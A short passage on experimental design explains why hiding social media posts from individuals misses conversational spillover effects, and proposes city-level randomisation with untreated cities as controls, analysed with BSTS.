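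An experiment that hid posts from individuals would miss any effect that spreads through conversation, because those people would still talk to others who saw the posts. The platform could include that effect by hiding the posts in randomly chosen cities instead. It would know the exact date when it started hiding them and could use the other cities as controls, much as Google did in its advertising experiment. BSTS would suit that design well, provided someone paid for enough interviews in every city.
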